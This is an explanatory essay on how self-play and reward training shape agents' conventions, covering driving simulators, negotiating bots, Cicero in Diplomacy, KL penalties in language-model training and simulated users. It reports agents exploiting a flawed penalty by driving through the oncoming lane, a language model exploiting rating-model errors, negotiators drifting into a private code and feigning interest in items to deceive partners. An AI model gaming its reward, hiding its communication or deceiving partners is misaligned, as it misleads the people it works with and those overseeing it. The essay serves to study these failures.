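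In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) show what can happen to a convention that the reward leaves out. They tried to build a similar system, training agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The map showed where side roads have a stop line, but the reward gave agents no reason to give way there. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would crash if neither changed speed.

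No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. The agents had learned a reliable way to avoid each other that had nothing to do with the traffic code. A person on the main road would expect to go first, so an agent pulling out of the side road could easily surprise them.

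A rule in the reward can also fail if the designer defines it badly. Sisask and colleagues penalised agents for crossing a line across their lane at a red light, and some agents drove around the line through the oncoming lane. At crossings where a pedestrian was waiting, the agents stopped only 39% of the time. Sisask and colleagues used a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and far less practice, which may explain why their agents crashed more often in standard tests. More practice wouldn't necessarily teach agents who should go first, since agents that all break the rule in the same way do well together. The researchers suggest more detailed rewards or some human data, and say they haven't found a general way to program a check on whether a car gave way.

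*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains driving agents in a detailed simulator, without any demonstrations. The simulator enforces the main traffic rules, for example by penalizing agents for driving against the direction of a lane, and fills each map with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The agents lead two benchmarks for driving a single car, and their realism is competitive with that of the strongest self-play method that uses a model of human driving. This is the best evidence that a carefully built simulator can replace recordings of human driving, though its designers had to specify a great deal.

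### Are the driving tests good enough?

TerraZero leads two benchmarks. One of them, which Gigaflow led in 2025, may not require much coordination. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that a simple program could score competitively on it by following its lane and checking for collisions. They selected 1,000 scenes in which cars have to negotiate with each other, then tested each agent with several kinds of traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an agent gets zero for a scene if it crashes, leaves the road or doesn't reach its destination.

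| Agent | With self-play traffic | With formula-driven traffic | With replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Imitation | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| Self-play combined with a rule-based planner | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |

The self-play agent did far better than the imitation model among cars that drove the way it did, but that advantage disappeared with replayed recordings of human drivers. This fits the warning from Hanabi that success with familiar partners is weak evidence of success with strangers. Replayed drivers can't react, which may make all three agents look worse, but that doesn't explain why the self-play agent also did much worse with formula-driven cars, which can react.

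The self-play agent in the table had a simple reward, so its result doesn't show that Gigaflow or TerraZero would fail in the same way. The combined agent's result suggests that written rules can make up for some of what self-play misses. That agent uses the planner's choice whenever the planner finds an acceptable one, and switches to the self-play agent otherwise.

None of these studies tested an agent on the road with people, or in a simulator with a human driver. They provide fairly good evidence that human data makes self-play driving more human-like, and that rules can have some of the same effect. They provide much less evidence about how a real driver would respond to either kind of agent.

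### Negotiators that drifted away from English

Language has many more conventions than traffic. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Neither negotiator knows how much each item is worth to the other, and neither gets anything unless they agree on how to divide the items. The researchers collected several thousand negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for good deals.

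When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the final division, so a private code that led to the same deal earned as much as English. To prevent this, the researchers let only one agent learn and used a fixed model that imitated people as its partner. The learning agent then had to write messages its partner could interpret, just as an agent trained as a best response to a human model has to make moves that work with that model.

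Training for good deals made the agents much better negotiators than imitation alone did. They also learned to pretend to want an item so that they could concede it later. A fixed partner can therefore keep an agent's language understandable without making the agent cooperative.

### Cicero

Diplomacy with conversation is a much harder test, because players have to persuade each other over many turns and may lie. Meta's Diplomacy research team described an agent for it, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero separates planning from writing:

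1. A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A piKL calculation improves these predictions and chooses Cicero's own orders, with a penalty for straying from human play.
3. A language model writes a message to another player, given the orders Cicero plans to play and the orders it expects or wants from that player.
4. Other models discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

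Cicero's language model learned from messages in about 40,000 human games. To connect words with plans, the researchers used another model to estimate which orders each sender intended to give and added those orders to the training examples. Reinforcement learning improved the planning but not the language model, so Cicero had no opportunity to develop a private code as the negotiators had.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an anonymous online league, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It averaged 25.8% of the score, about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get. Its opponents averaged 12.4%, less than half of Cicero's share, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for Cicero lowers the average of the other six players.

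The league result shows that people could play with Cicero in ordinary language, but not how much the conversation helped it. Diplodocus took a similar share, 27%, in games where nobody could talk. The comparison is only a loose one because the opponents were different, but it suggests that planning alone could account for much of Cicero's success.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, using more than 200 hours of the players' time, and analysed the messages for promises, persuasion and deception. Cicero won most of the games, but the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy and hadn't mastered persuasion. They argue that an agent would also need to keep its words consistent with its actions and be able to discuss alliances as well as individual moves.

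Cicero is good evidence that imitation can teach an agent to use language people understand, and that piKL can produce strong play alongside it. It is weaker evidence that either method makes an agent a good ally.

### The same penalty in language models

A language model is first trained by behaviour cloning on text written by people. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece, which is a word or part of a word. The model learns to predict the next piece by minimising the sum of −log π(next piece | text so far) over an enormous amount of text. It learns spelling, grammar and politeness the same way a driving clone learns to keep left.

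It also learns to write like everyone else in the data, including people who are wrong or unhelpful. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and often follow this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model trains to score well with that second model. In the standard version, it maximises

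E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖τ),

where r(y) is the predicted rating of an answer y, and τ is the language model before this stage. The best policy is

π(y) ∝ τ(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

This is the piKL rule, with a predicted rating in place of the expected game score and β in place of λ. The anchor keeps the model's language human and limits how much the model can exploit mistakes in the ratings. Suppose the rating model mistakenly rates a bizarre answer 5 points higher than a good one, and τ considers the bizarre answer a million times less likely. With β = 0.5, the trained model is still about 45 times more likely to give the good answer, but with β = 0.25 it is about 485 times more likely to give the bizarre one.

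The comparison with Diplomacy has limits. Diplomacy players respond to each other's moves, while in this kind of training the model usually gives a single answer, which is rated, and the exchange ends. The anchor has also learned from selected examples of good answers, some written by other models, so staying close to it isn't quite the same as staying close to people.

In 2025, several developers weakened or dropped the penalty when training models to reason. DeepSeek kept it for R1, but replaced the anchor with the current model every 400 steps. As with repeated piKL updates, this limits the change in each stage of training but not the total change. ByteDance removed the penalty in its DAPO method, as did Mistral for Magistral and the Allen Institute for Olmo 3. For V3.2, DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject and reported that maths could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

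These decisions make sense when a program can check the answer, because there is no rating model to fool and the answer can count as correct even if nobody understands the steps. But the old problem can return. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without example answers, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered performance. The 2025 methods show that a model can reason well without staying close to its anchor, but they don't show that a model can do without an anchor when it talks with people.

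### Practising with simulated users

Rating one answer at a time can teach an assistant to guess when it should ask. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Asking which one the user means takes half a minute, while correcting a wrong guess takes three minutes. Guessing wastes a minute and a half on average, so asking is better. But someone who sees only the next message may prefer the guess because it contains an answer.

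*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rates a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. During training, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each possible reply. The assistant earns a higher reward for replies that lead to a better result with less effort from the user. This is close to training a best response to a human model, except that the model simulates a user instead of a cook.

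On average, the trained assistant performed 18.5% better on its tasks than the baselines, and other language models rated it 46.3% higher for interactivity. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time participants spent by 10.4%. The human results are smaller but more convincing, because a language model that judges conversations may favor the same kinds of responses as the one that simulated the user.

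A simulated user can also be too easy to work with. Chat models learn to be clear, patient and thorough, and they tend to stay that way when told to act as the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate what people type to assistants. When this model played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user.

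The test used simulated people, so it doesn't establish which figure is more accurate. But it suggests that an assistant trained with an ordinary chat model playing the user may learn to depend on users who explain themselves well. A model that faithfully imitates hurried, vague people could be a better training partner, even though people wouldn't want an assistant to write that way.
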